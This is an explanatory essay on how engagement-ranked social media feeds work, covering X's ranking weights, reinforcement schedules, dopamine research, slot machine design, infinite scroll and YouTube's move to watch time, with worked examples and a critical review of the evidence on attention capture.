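# Engagement-optimised feeds and attention capture: how they work, what they do to users, and whether AI systems trained on engagement behave the same way

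## What a feed is and how it learns from its users

A feed is the stream of posts, pictures or videos that a social media app shows when a user opens it. On most large apps, software chooses and orders the items separately for each user, mainly by estimating how likely that user is to watch, like, comment on or share each one. This recorded behaviour is usually called engagement, and a feed that sorts items by predicted engagement is an engagement-optimised feed. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all run such feeds.

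Critics say these feeds keep people longer than they would like and harm some users, especially young ones. Defenders answer that people spend time on what they value. A related debate has since begun about chatbots, because some developers have trained them on the same kind of engagement signal.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three models of how a post can reach someone. In the subscription model, users see posts from the accounts they follow. In the network model, they also see posts that those accounts share, which is how a post goes viral. In the purely algorithmic model, predicted engagement alone determines what users see, regardless of whom they follow. Real apps mix the three, and TikTok's For You page is close to the algorithmic end.

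### One pass through the cycle

X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because outsiders can examine how its feed works. On 13 August 2026 the company published the code behind For You, the default view in the app, and the numbers that set the ranking. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair".

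The cycle starts when someone opens the app. There are too many posts to examine each one carefully without making the user wait, so a fast, rough search first cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. On X, one system supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for promising ones. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

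A model then estimates the probability of each action the user might take on each remaining post. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code from August 2026. They cover unwelcome reactions, such as muting the author or reporting the post, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.

These estimates are based mostly on past behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the model looks at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users are similar if they have reacted to many of the same posts, and two posts are similar if many of the same users have reacted to them. The system doesn't need to be told that a video is funny or that a user likes jokes. A person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, produces reactions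 to more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still wrong most of the time. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. In the essay's view, these systems are powerful in aggregate because they can find what will do well with large numbers of people or with a particular niche.

The app then turns the predictions into a single score. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and most platforms do something similar:

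score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a second × expected seconds of viewing) + …

Each kind of reaction has a weight, a number that determines how much it counts. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company set the weights.

The app then adjusts the scores and shows the items in the resulting order. To keep one busy account from filling the screen, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It selects 50 posts in order to show 35, because some will fail later checks.

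As the user scrolls, the app records what they do, including which posts they skip. These records are hard to interpret because people pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like for the first post may partly reflect its position. The company then retrains the model on these records, and the cycle repeats with slightly different predictions.

The last step can have surprising effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% relative to everyone else's, and its overall use rose by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform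 removed the boost.

Luo and his co-authors think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content and could not tell, because a system that rarely shows something collects few reactions to it. The campaign supplied the missing reactions, and the retrained system adjusted its recommendations in response. The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. Their explanation is less certain, but it fits the platform's logs, in which later recommendations included more related content.

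Because of this gap in the data, many systems deliberately experiment. X can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place, and optional code, off by default, would choose that post using a simple form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. X's main ranker instead learns to predict what users will do, and the company sets weights that determine how much each action counts.

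### A ranking worked by hand

Suppose only two videos, a tutorial and a quarrel between two strangers, are competing for the top place. The numbers here are invented. The model gives the tutorial a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and 20 expected seconds of viewing. It gives the quarrel a 5% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a comment and 18 expected seconds. The company counts a like as 1 and a second of viewing as 0.02, and it is considering two weights for a comment.

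| | Likes | Viewing | Comments at weight 1 | Total | Comments at weight 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | **0.51** | 0.15 | **0.65** |
| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.06 | **0.47** | 0.90 | **1.31** |

The tutorial scores slightly higher than the quarrel when comments have a weight of 1, but the quarrel scores twice as high as the tutorial when the weight is 15. The videos, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weight decides what the user sees. The order flips at a weight of just 1.8.

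In X's August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. Some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and Antipov describes how X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

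If we score the two invented videos with X's weights, treating a comment as a reply and counting each second of viewing at X's weight of 0.004, the quarrel gets about 0.40 and the tutorial about 0.18. But X also gives a tap on "not interested" a weight of −43.2. If the quarrel has even a 0.5% chance of such a tap and the tutorial has none, the lead disappears. This is only a sketch, because the real sum has dozens more terms. Ranking by engagement therefore doesn't necessarily favour quarrels. Much depends on which reactions the company counts and whether annoyed users tap anything.

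The weights also change over time. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, relays figures from 2023, when Twitter published part of its code. A reply was then worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. By December, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had moved to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, notes on the latest release by a commentator called Mick.

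### Why engagement, and why time is money

A company presumably wants users who are content and who come back, and it certainly wants income. A program can't use these goals to choose between a tutorial and a quarrel, because nobody can measure how one video changes a person's chance of still using the app next year. But a like or a skip arrives within seconds, for every item. The company therefore optimises engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what it wants. Treating engagement as a sign of what users want requires a further assumption, called revealed preference, that what people choose shows what they want.

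Companies usually value retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or longer, more than engagement. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, says teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but company leaders would generally give up a significant amount of it for a small increase in long-run retention.

Companies find out whether a change helps by running A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to random groups of users. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between large groups can be attributed to the change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from several large platforms. It reports that the tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. Teams also keep some users on the old version for longer,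 typically 6 to 12 months, to measure the combined effect of the new features.

The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. A company that looked only at the first three weeks would have rejected a change that was good for its business.

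Advertising makes users' time a source of income. Most social apps charge nothing for ordinary use and sell space between the posts. Advertisers pay when an ad appears or when someone taps on it, so a user who scrolls for 40 minutes passes roughly twice as many paid slots as one who stops after 20. A service funded by a flat monthly fee would earn the same from both. Ranking seems to increase the time people spend. In one Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users who received a feed closer to date order were spending 3% less time on the app after ten days, and their time was still falling when the experiment ended. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because Facebook's normal ranking uses many other factors too.

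Because income tends to rise with the time users spend, companies have a standing reason to prefer designs that lengthen visits. The link is imperfect, since a user who gets fed up and deletes the app sees no more ads. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive feed designers' decisions, and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one.

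### Ranking, interface and supply

Complaints about "the algorithm" often fail to distinguish between the ranking objective, the interface and the content. The ranking objective is the score described above, with its predictions and weights. The interface is how items reach the user, and includes autoplaying videos, notifications, swiping and infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user nears the end of the page. The content comes mostly from people outside the company, many of whom badly want it to rank high.

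A company can change a feed's ranking without changing its interface, or the reverse. For example, a feed in date order can scroll forever, and an engagement-ranked one could stop after 35 posts. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, their expertise is useful for the interface, while the ranking mostly looks for patterns in behaviour and uses very little human insight about what makes a good recommendation. So a company might have designed its interface to hook people without designing its ranking to do so. The ranking could still hook people without anyone having intended it. The essay gives the example of online advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the picture as a success, because the data doesn't record the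 disgust of the other 999.

People who supply the posts also learn what the feed promotes. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. On X, where replies carry a large weight, some users write posts only to collect them. X has begun to label such posts, and says in its description of the label that predicted replies to them no longer count. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code.

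This makes the full effects of ranking hard to measure with an A/B test. When a company changes the ranking for a small random group of users, authors keep writing for everyone else, so the test measures only how viewers respond to the kinds of posts authors already write. If the company then makes the same change for all users, authors may change what they write.

This raises three questions. How do these feeds keep people using them, and how much of that effect comes from the ranking? Does it harm those people? And do AI systems such as chatbots behave the same way when developers train them on engagement?

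## 1930s to 2000s: variable rewards and novelty in the laboratory and the casino

One common explanation of why people keep scrolling comes from experiments on rats and pigeons. In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner built a box in which a hungry rat could press a lever for food while a device recorded every press. Skinner made the pellets by hand and later recalled that he stopped rewarding every press partly to make his supply last. The rats kept pressing, at a pace that depended on which presses he rewarded.

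A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Skinner and Charles Ferster catalogued many of these schedules in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), working mostly with pigeons that pecked at a disc. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many times the animal has responded. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next response collects it. Either kind can be fixed, so that the animal can learn when the reward is due, or variable, so that it can't.

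| Schedule | Which press earns food | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth press, say | A fast run, then a pause after the food |
| Variable ratio | Every tenth on average, but unpredictably | Fast and steady, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first press after one minute, say | Slow after the food, then faster as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | The first press after an unpredictable wait | Steady but slower |

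A slot machine pays out on something close to a variable-ratio schedule, because every play has some chance of winning and more plays bring more wins. Checking a phone for a friend's reply is more like a variable-interval schedule, since looking ten times in a minute doesn't make the friend answer sooner.

### Why the pressing outlasts the food

If the experimenter stops providing food, the animal eventually stops pressing, which psychologists call extinction. An animal that used to get food for every press gives up fairly soon, while one that got food only now and then keeps pressing for much longer.

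One explanation is that the second animal can't easily tell that anything has changed. If a lever has always delivered food on every press, a single blank is good evidence that it has stopped working. If it has always delivered food on exactly every fifth press, five blanks in a row are enough. But if each press has a one in five chance of delivering food, a working lever will produce five blanks in a row 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The probability doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 14 blanks. Another explanation is that the animal has learned to keep pressing despite disappointment, because in the past food came when it pressed again after a blank.

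The two explanations can both be true, and both suggest why someone might keep scrolling through a dull stretch. If good posts turn up irregularly, five bad ones give a user little basis for deciding whether to stop.

### Learning from surprise

Skinner's schedules describe behaviour but don't explain how an animal learns what to expect. Later theories explained this with the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to an experiment by Leon Kamin. Once a rat had fully learned that one signal predicted an outcome, Kamin presented a second signal together with the first. The rat learned almost nothing about the second signal, even though the outcome came with it every time, because the outcome was no longer a surprise.

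A simple version of the theory fits on one line:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every lever press gives a reward of 2, an animal that expects nothing has a prediction error of +2 on the first press. Its expectation then rises to 0.2, so the next error is 1.8, and the one after that is 1.62. After 20 presses the error is down to about 0.24, and after 50 it is about 0.01. The reward is still 2 on every press, but the animal now learns almost nothing from it because it predicts the reward almost exactly.

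If a lever instead gives a reward of 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, the average is again 2, and the animal's expectation settles near 2. But no single press gives 2, so each win produces an error of about +8 and each unrewarded press an error of about −2, however long the animal keeps pressing. A win raises the expectation to 2.8, and the next four unrewarded presses lower it to about 1.8.

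These errors cancel out over time, since one +8 offsets four −2s, so the uncertain lever doesn't produce a surplus of pleasant surprises, contrary to some popular accounts. The theory explains why the animal never finishes learning about the lever, but not, by itself, why anyone would prefer it to the steady one. Uncertainty may be attractive in itself. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, activity in the brain's dopamine system tracks both the average size of a reward and its uncertainty. For a simple win-or-nothing bet, uncertainty is greatest when the chance of winning is one half.

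### What dopamine has to do with it

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reported that many dopamine cells in monkeys behaved much like the prediction error in the equation. They fired more when a reward came as a surprise, did not change their firing when the monkey fully expected it, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. When a signal reliably predicted the reward, the cells responded to the signal. Later recordings showed that the response grows with the size of the error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, points out that a cell's firing rate can't fall below zero, so it has less room to decrease after a disappointment than to increase after a pleasant surprise.

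This seems to conflict with the popular idea that dopamine is pleasure and that each swipe delivers a "hit" of it. A thirsty animal presumably enjoys a drink it expected, yet these cells don't respond to that drink. An article from the German broadcaster DW, *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026), calls dopamine "the brain's reward and pleasure neurotransmitter" and says endless scrolling dulls the brain's response to it. But it also quotes Marlene Ebster, who led a review of 42 studies of short videos, as saying there is still not enough evidence to conclude that they cause "extreme dopamine effects".

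The prediction-error account is incomplete too. In the 1997 recordings, only 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells fitted it. Dudhabhate and Costa list later findings that are hard to reconcile with it. Dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and it contributes to learning even when there is no reward. They think the field may be about to improve the theory substantially or abandon it. The behavioural findings about schedules don't depend on the theory, since Skinner obtained them without measuring anything in the brain.

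### New things as rewards

People work for food and money, but they also tend to choose things simply because they are unfamiliar, which psychologists call novelty-seeking. This is often sensible, because an untried option may be better than the current favourite, and trying it once can improve later choices. Calculating exactly how much a try is worth is laborious, so programmers often give each new option an inflated starting value. The program then keeps trying new options until experience brings their values down.

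Brain scans suggested that people might do something similar. In *Absolute coding of stimulus novelty in the human substantia nigra/VTA*, Bunzeck and Düzel (2006) found that a midbrain region containing many dopamine cells responded to novelty itself, and not to familiar things that were rare, unpleasant or the target of a search. In another experiment, described in *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, a signal that a new picture was coming activated the region more than a signal for a familiar one, much as a signal for a reward does.

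Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, tested whether novelty changes what people choose, which a scan alone doesn't show. They used 64 grey landscape photographs and showed people half of them eight times each beforehand. In the main task, people chose repeatedly among four photographs, each with its own hidden chance of paying £1. Every so often, a different photograph, either familiar or new, replaced one of the four. People had no information about the payoff of either kind, and the new ones paid no better on average, so a purely rational player would have ignored the difference.

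The players' choices fitted a model in which a new photograph started with a value of 41 pence and a familiar one with 37 pence, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. This is a small effect in only 15 adults, some of whom tended to favour the familiar photographs. Wittmann and her colleagues compare it to shoppers trying a product again because its packaging has changed.

In their model, the bonus wears off as the player learns how much reward a photograph brings. A feed shows a new item at every swipe, so each one could in principle carry a fresh bonus. The size of that bonus is uncertain, because the hundredth dance video isn't new in the way the first was. Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026) found that mice's brain responses to a new object or place, and the way they explore, depend on how similar it is to familiar ones. The risk of trying something new also matters. Rats avoid unfamiliar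 food, presumably because it might make them ill, whereas a bad video wastes only a second or two of a person's time.

### From slot machines to product design

Skinner compared gambling to a variable-ratio schedule. Unlike a pigeon, which gets its food free, a gambler pays for every play and loses money on average, which makes the gambler's persistence more striking. Manufacturers of gambling machines found ways to strengthen that persistence.

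The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes slot machine design in *Addiction by Design* (2012), based on long research among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Buttons replaced the lever and stored credit replaced coins, which removed the pauses between plays. Designers could also make jackpot symbols stop just above or below the winning line more often than they would by chance, so that a loss looked like a narrow miss. On newer machines, a player can bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes 20 credits and wins 5 has lost 15, but the machine lights up and plays the sounds of a win. Many of the heavy gamblers Schüll met said they were no longer playing to win but to stay in a trance-like state they called the zone. A big win could be unwelcome if it interrupted play.

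The zone is hard to explain by prizes alone. If these players had kept playing only for the next win, they should have cared more about winning. Speed and the lack of interruptions seem to matter in their own right, and both are features of the interface.

Product designers openly adopted variable rewards. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a handbook for app builders, describes a four-step cycle. A trigger such as a notification prompts a simple action such as opening the app. The user gets a variable reward, then adds something to the product, perhaps a photo or a new account to follow, which sets up the next trigger. Eyal refers to Skinner's work and treats scrolling through a feed as a kind of hunt for something good.

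A handbook is evidence of what designers were reading, but not of whether the method works or how many companies followed it. A feed will also deliver uneven rewards without any designer intending it if its ranker makes wrong predictions about most individual items.

### Does posting follow the same rules?

Posting for likes is similar enough to an animal pressing a lever for rewards that the comparison can be tested. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They applied a theory of how fast animals respond. Taking and uploading a picture takes effort, which is a reason to wait, but if posts usually bring many likes, waiting means missing more of them. People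 who learn from likes should therefore post sooner when their recent posts have received many likes.

On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model fit better than a model in which likes had no effect. Since popular users might post more for other reasons, the researchers also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes whenever they wanted, and the researchers changed the number of likes halfway through. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19.

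So likes affect posting, but the effect is modest given that the higher range contains about three times as many likes on average. The experiment also varied the number of likes, not their unpredictability. Nobody compared people who always got ten likes with people who got anything from none to twenty. The theory makes the same prediction for ratio and interval schedules, so we can't infer from its success which kind social media resembles.

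Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested a competing explanation, that people simply keep up their usual pace of posting. They compared seven models on the posting records of 2,696 Twitter users, and fixed their analysis plan in advance for most of the sample. A mixture of reward learning and habit performed best, and it also beat the model that Lindström and colleagues had used. The more often people posted, the more their behaviour looked like habit. Frequent posters also seemed to adjust less when a post did worse than expected, similar to the animals that keep pressing after the food stops. However, the differences between people were small, and the researchers found no relation between wellbeing and either habit or reward learning.

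### Is a feed a variable-ratio schedule?

Most people scroll far more than they post, and neither study looked at scrolling. Turner and colleagues suggest studying it in future work. They also warn that their model is too simple even for posting. It assumes a ratio schedule on which the number of likes doesn't depend on how long a person waits between posts, which they think is unlikely in practice.

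The mismatch is larger for scrolling. On a variable-ratio schedule most presses produce nothing, but a swipe almost always produces something, so a feed mainly varies how good the reward is rather than whether it comes. Suppose that four videos in five are worth 1 to a viewer and the fifth is worth 6. The average is 2, as with both levers above. Once the viewer expects that average, the prediction errors settle at −1 and +4, so the surprises and the learning continue. Any five videos in a row still have a 33% chance of all being dull.

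But a viewer who watches those five videos has received a total reward of 5, while a pigeon that pecks through five blanks has received nothing. The viewer might keep watching because mild amusement is better than the alternative, even if the reward schedule has no effect. If a dull video feels like a blank, though, the comparison with the pigeon is still fairly good. Modern slot machines also make the distinction between a reward and a blank less clear, since many of their "wins" are small returns that vary in size.

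A swipe also differs from a lever press because it ends the current video, while pressing a lever takes nothing away from the animal. Better videos can therefore lead to fewer swipes per minute, whereas more food makes a pigeon peck faster. A feed also adjusts to its user, but the odds in the basic laboratory schedule stay the same whatever the animal does. The same app may reward repeated checking for likes and messages on something closer to a variable-interval schedule. "Variable reward" is a fair description of all this, but the evidence doesn't support the more specific term "variable-ratio schedule".

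A direct test would show two groups videos of the same average quality, keep the quality steady for one group and vary it for the other, and measure how long each group stays and how often it returns. If the variation itself keeps people watching, the second group should stay longer.

### Switching to escape boredom

*Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) provides better evidence on whether moving to the next video helps as people hope. It reports seven experiments with 1,223 people. In the first, people spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones. They typically skipped ahead eight times in the dull set and four in the interesting one. So boredom makes people switch, and a second experiment suggested that they expect switching to help. Students imagined watching with and without the ability to skip, and 81% preferred to have it.

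In the remaining experiments, people tried both. In one, students spent ten minutes with a single video that they couldn't skip and ten minutes moving freely among seven five-minute videos. The researchers had checked beforehand that the videos were about equally interesting, and half of the students did the two parts in the opposite order. All the students rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

| What people did | Participants | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
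|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined both situations | 231 students | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Switched between videos | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Skipped within one long video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Used YouTube as they normally would | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Switched between articles | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Switched between videos | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Students expected switching to make them less bored, but it made them slightly more bored. With the supplied videos, they also found the experience less satisfying and less meaningful. The YouTube test is the closest to ordinary use, because people chose what to watch and had an endless supply of videos. It also produced the weakest of the three student results. The difference in boredom was small and disappeared in a second analysis, and satisfaction was the same with or without switching.

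The older and more varied adults in the last two experiments showed no overall difference in boredom, but they were more bored in whichever part came second, perhaps because they were tiring of the study. In the last experiment, people who had just sampled many videos also felt more strongly that they were missing others, which Tam and Inzlicht suggest may have made the single video harder to sit through.

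The experiments suggest that switching relieves boredom less than young people expect, and sometimes makes it slightly worse. They lasted only minutes and used mostly documentary clips, so they don't show what happens during an hour on a personalised feed such as TikTok's. But they do weaken the revealed-preference assumption that people's choices show what they want. Students who preferred to switch expected to be less bored, and in the experiments with supplied videos that expectation was wrong on average.

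## 2006 to 2018: endless pages and ranking by engagement

Most web pages in the early 2000s came to an end. A search engine, for example, listed ten results and a link to the next page. On Facebook, which opened in 2004, people had to visit each friend's profile to find out what that friend was doing. Choosing the next profile was a natural moment to stop.

Facebook launched the News Feed, a single page that collected friends' updates, in September 2006. *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms* (Piccardi and Saveski, 2025) dates the company's algorithmic feed to 2011. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter and Instagram switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021.

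### Removing the places to stop

The inventors of infinite scroll wanted to save users some clicking. In 2005 Nick Craswell, Julie Farago and Hugh Williams saw in usage records that people using MSN's image search often clicked through to further pages, so they made the results load continuously. The designer Aza Raskin came up with the same idea in 2006, for the same reason, according to *The User Condition 02*, from the Institute of Network Cultures.

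Infinite scroll is a clear improvement for someone who wants a picture of an oak tree, because they stop when they find one. But a person reading a feed usually isn't looking for anything in particular, and the bottom of the page was one of the few things that prompted them to consider whether to continue. *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design decision* points out that numbered pages also showed people how much they had already looked at.

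Raskin has come to regret the invention, and said so again to The Times in 2026 (Morris, 2026, in *Newsletter*). In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he estimates that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is nearly 12 billion hours a day, or more than two hours for each of five billion people. He therefore seems to count nearly all scrolling as waste. The figure doesn't measure how much less people would scroll if pages still ended.

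Autoplay removes a different stopping point, the end of a video. The next video starts by itself, so the viewer has to act to stop watching instead of having to choose something to continue.

### Adding uncertain rewards

Someone reading a feed in date order was up to date once they had read the newest post, but pull-to-refresh gave them a reason to try again. The user drags the list down past its top, and the app checks for new posts. iMore's *Hall of fame* credits Loren Brichter with introducing the gesture in Tweetie 2, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. Twitter bought Tweetie in April 2010 and sought a patent on the gesture a few months later, according to iClarified's *Twitter Tries to Patent Pull-to-Refresh* (2012).

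Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compared the pull-to-refresh gesture to pulling a slot machine's lever, because people keep doing it even when nothing is there, Make Tech Easier reports. The reward is unpredictable, but on a date-ordered feed the gesture is closer to a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable wait, as when checking for a friend's reply. The slot machine comparison fits better on a ranked feed, where each pull can bring up a different selection of posts.

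Facebook's like button, which arrived in 2009, made posting uncertain in a similar way. It let friends show they enjoyed a photo with a single tap instead of a written comment. The total appeared under the photo, and the person who posted it couldn't predict how high it would go. In International Business Times' *Is social media hacking your brain*, Harris compares waiting for likes to gambling too. The button also gave Facebook a simple reaction to count and predict, even for posts that drew no comments.

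Notifications prompt people to return to an app after they have closed it. For example, a user may get a message that someone has reacted to their photo. The message often leaves out how good the news is, so they have to open the app to find out.

### A catalogue of designs

Platforms now use these features alongside many others. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined all 17 services that the European Commission had listed as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The services included shops and app stores as well as social media.

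In spring and summer 2024, the researchers created accounts for an invented 17-year-old girl in Europe. They recorded themselves browsing, following accounts and posting, and used a second invented teenager to reply. Then they stayed away for a week to see which messages arrived, came back, and tried to delete the accounts. They found 63 kinds of engagement-prolonging design, meaning features that bring people to a service more often, keep them there longer or get them to disclose more. They counted 583 instances across the 17 websites and 16 apps and sorted them into four strategies.

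| Strategy | Example | Share of the 334 instances in apps |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure people to do something | Unread badges, countdown timers, "streaks" of daily contact | 34.4% |
| Lull them into continuing | Infinite scroll, autoplay, ready-written replies | 27.5% |
| Entice them with a reward | Like counts, hints about who has viewed a profile | 20.1% |
| Trap them by making it hard to leave | Five steps to log out of TikTok, but one to log in | 17.9% |

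Pressure was the most common strategy, though infinite scroll and autoplay get much of the public attention. The designs also work in sequence. On LinkedIn, a red badge leads the user to a suggestion that they congratulate a contact. The suggestion opens a prewritten message, and one tap sends it, which gives the contact a badge too.

Every service had some of these designs. Chen and colleagues counted 36 in TikTok's app and nine in Apple's App Store. Social media apps averaged 27.5 and shopping apps 14.8. The researchers connect this difference to social media's dependence on attention. Advertising is a plausible reason, but social apps also have more places to put such features because they include friends, messages and public posts.

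The count gives equal weight to an unread badge and an endless feed, though the badge may add seconds to a visit and the feed an hour. Only trials that remove a feature can measure how much time it adds. The researchers acknowledge that people may appreciate autoplay or a reminder of a friend's birthday, which makes it hard to write a rule against such features. They saw little sign that the services treated teenagers differently, since the designs on the girl's account were much like those an adult would expect.

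### YouTube changes what it counts

A site with an endless page has to choose what to show next. YouTube used to suggest videos that were likely to get clicks, which helped those with misleading titles and provocative thumbnails whether or not anyone watched them for long. In March 2012 it began to favour suggestions that would increase the time people spent watching. YouTube said it counted the videos people watched afterwards as well as the suggested one, so a video could do well by leading to a longer visit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012) reports that YouTube extended the change to search in October.

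The company gave several reasons. People were watching four billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had plenty of room to grow. More viewing would bring more revenue. The company also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, which is the simplest form of the revealed-preference assumption.

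The average time viewers spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 later that year, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. YouTube said total viewing time rose immediately, but Softpedia reported that total time on the site had fallen along with the number of views. The change seems to have worked in the longer run. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's account of a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term increase in retention. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that watch time then grew by 50% a year. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, as more people got smartphones.

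### How a network learned watch time

By 2016 YouTube was recommending videos with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one network that picks out candidates and another that ranks them. Together they had about a billion adjustable numbers and learned from hundreds of billions of examples, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). The engineers had noticed that users prefer new videos, though not at the expense of relevance. A network trained on past viewing tends to favour older videos, so the engineers gave it the age of each example during training and set the age to zero when it made recommendations.

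To teach the second network to predict watch time, the engineers adapted a standard method called logistic regression. Every time YouTube shows someone a video, it creates an example, which counts as positive if the person clicks and negative if not. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without one. YouTube's engineers instead gave each clicked example a weight equal to the number of seconds the person watched, and left the others at 1. A click followed by a minute of viewing therefore counted as much as 60 clicks followed by a second each. The odds became:

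total seconds watched ÷ showings without a click

Since most showings don't lead to a click, the result is close to the average number of seconds watched per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A has an enticing title but disappoints viewers within ten seconds, while video B attracts fewer viewers but keeps them watching for a minute.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
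| Clicks | 50 | 20 |
| Seconds watched after each click | 10 | 60 |
| Total seconds watched | 500 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 50 ÷ 950 = 0.05 | 20 ÷ 980 = 0.02 |
| Odds weighted by seconds | 500 ÷ 950 = 0.53 | 1,200 ÷ 980 = 1.22 |
| True average seconds per showing | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, and ranking by watch time puts B first. The weighted odds are slightly too high for both videos but close enough to rank them. The real network estimates the same quantity for each pairing of user and video from hundreds of facts about both, rather than keeping a separate tally for each video.

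Watch time is also a flawed measure. If five people in 1,000 open a conspiracy documentary and each watches for ten minutes, it gets 3,000 seconds of watch time, more than either of the other two videos, although 995 people ignored it. Watch time also doesn't distinguish viewers who learned something from viewers who couldn't look away. YouTube warned video makers in 2012 that making videos longer might not help, because it is harder to hold people's attention for longer.

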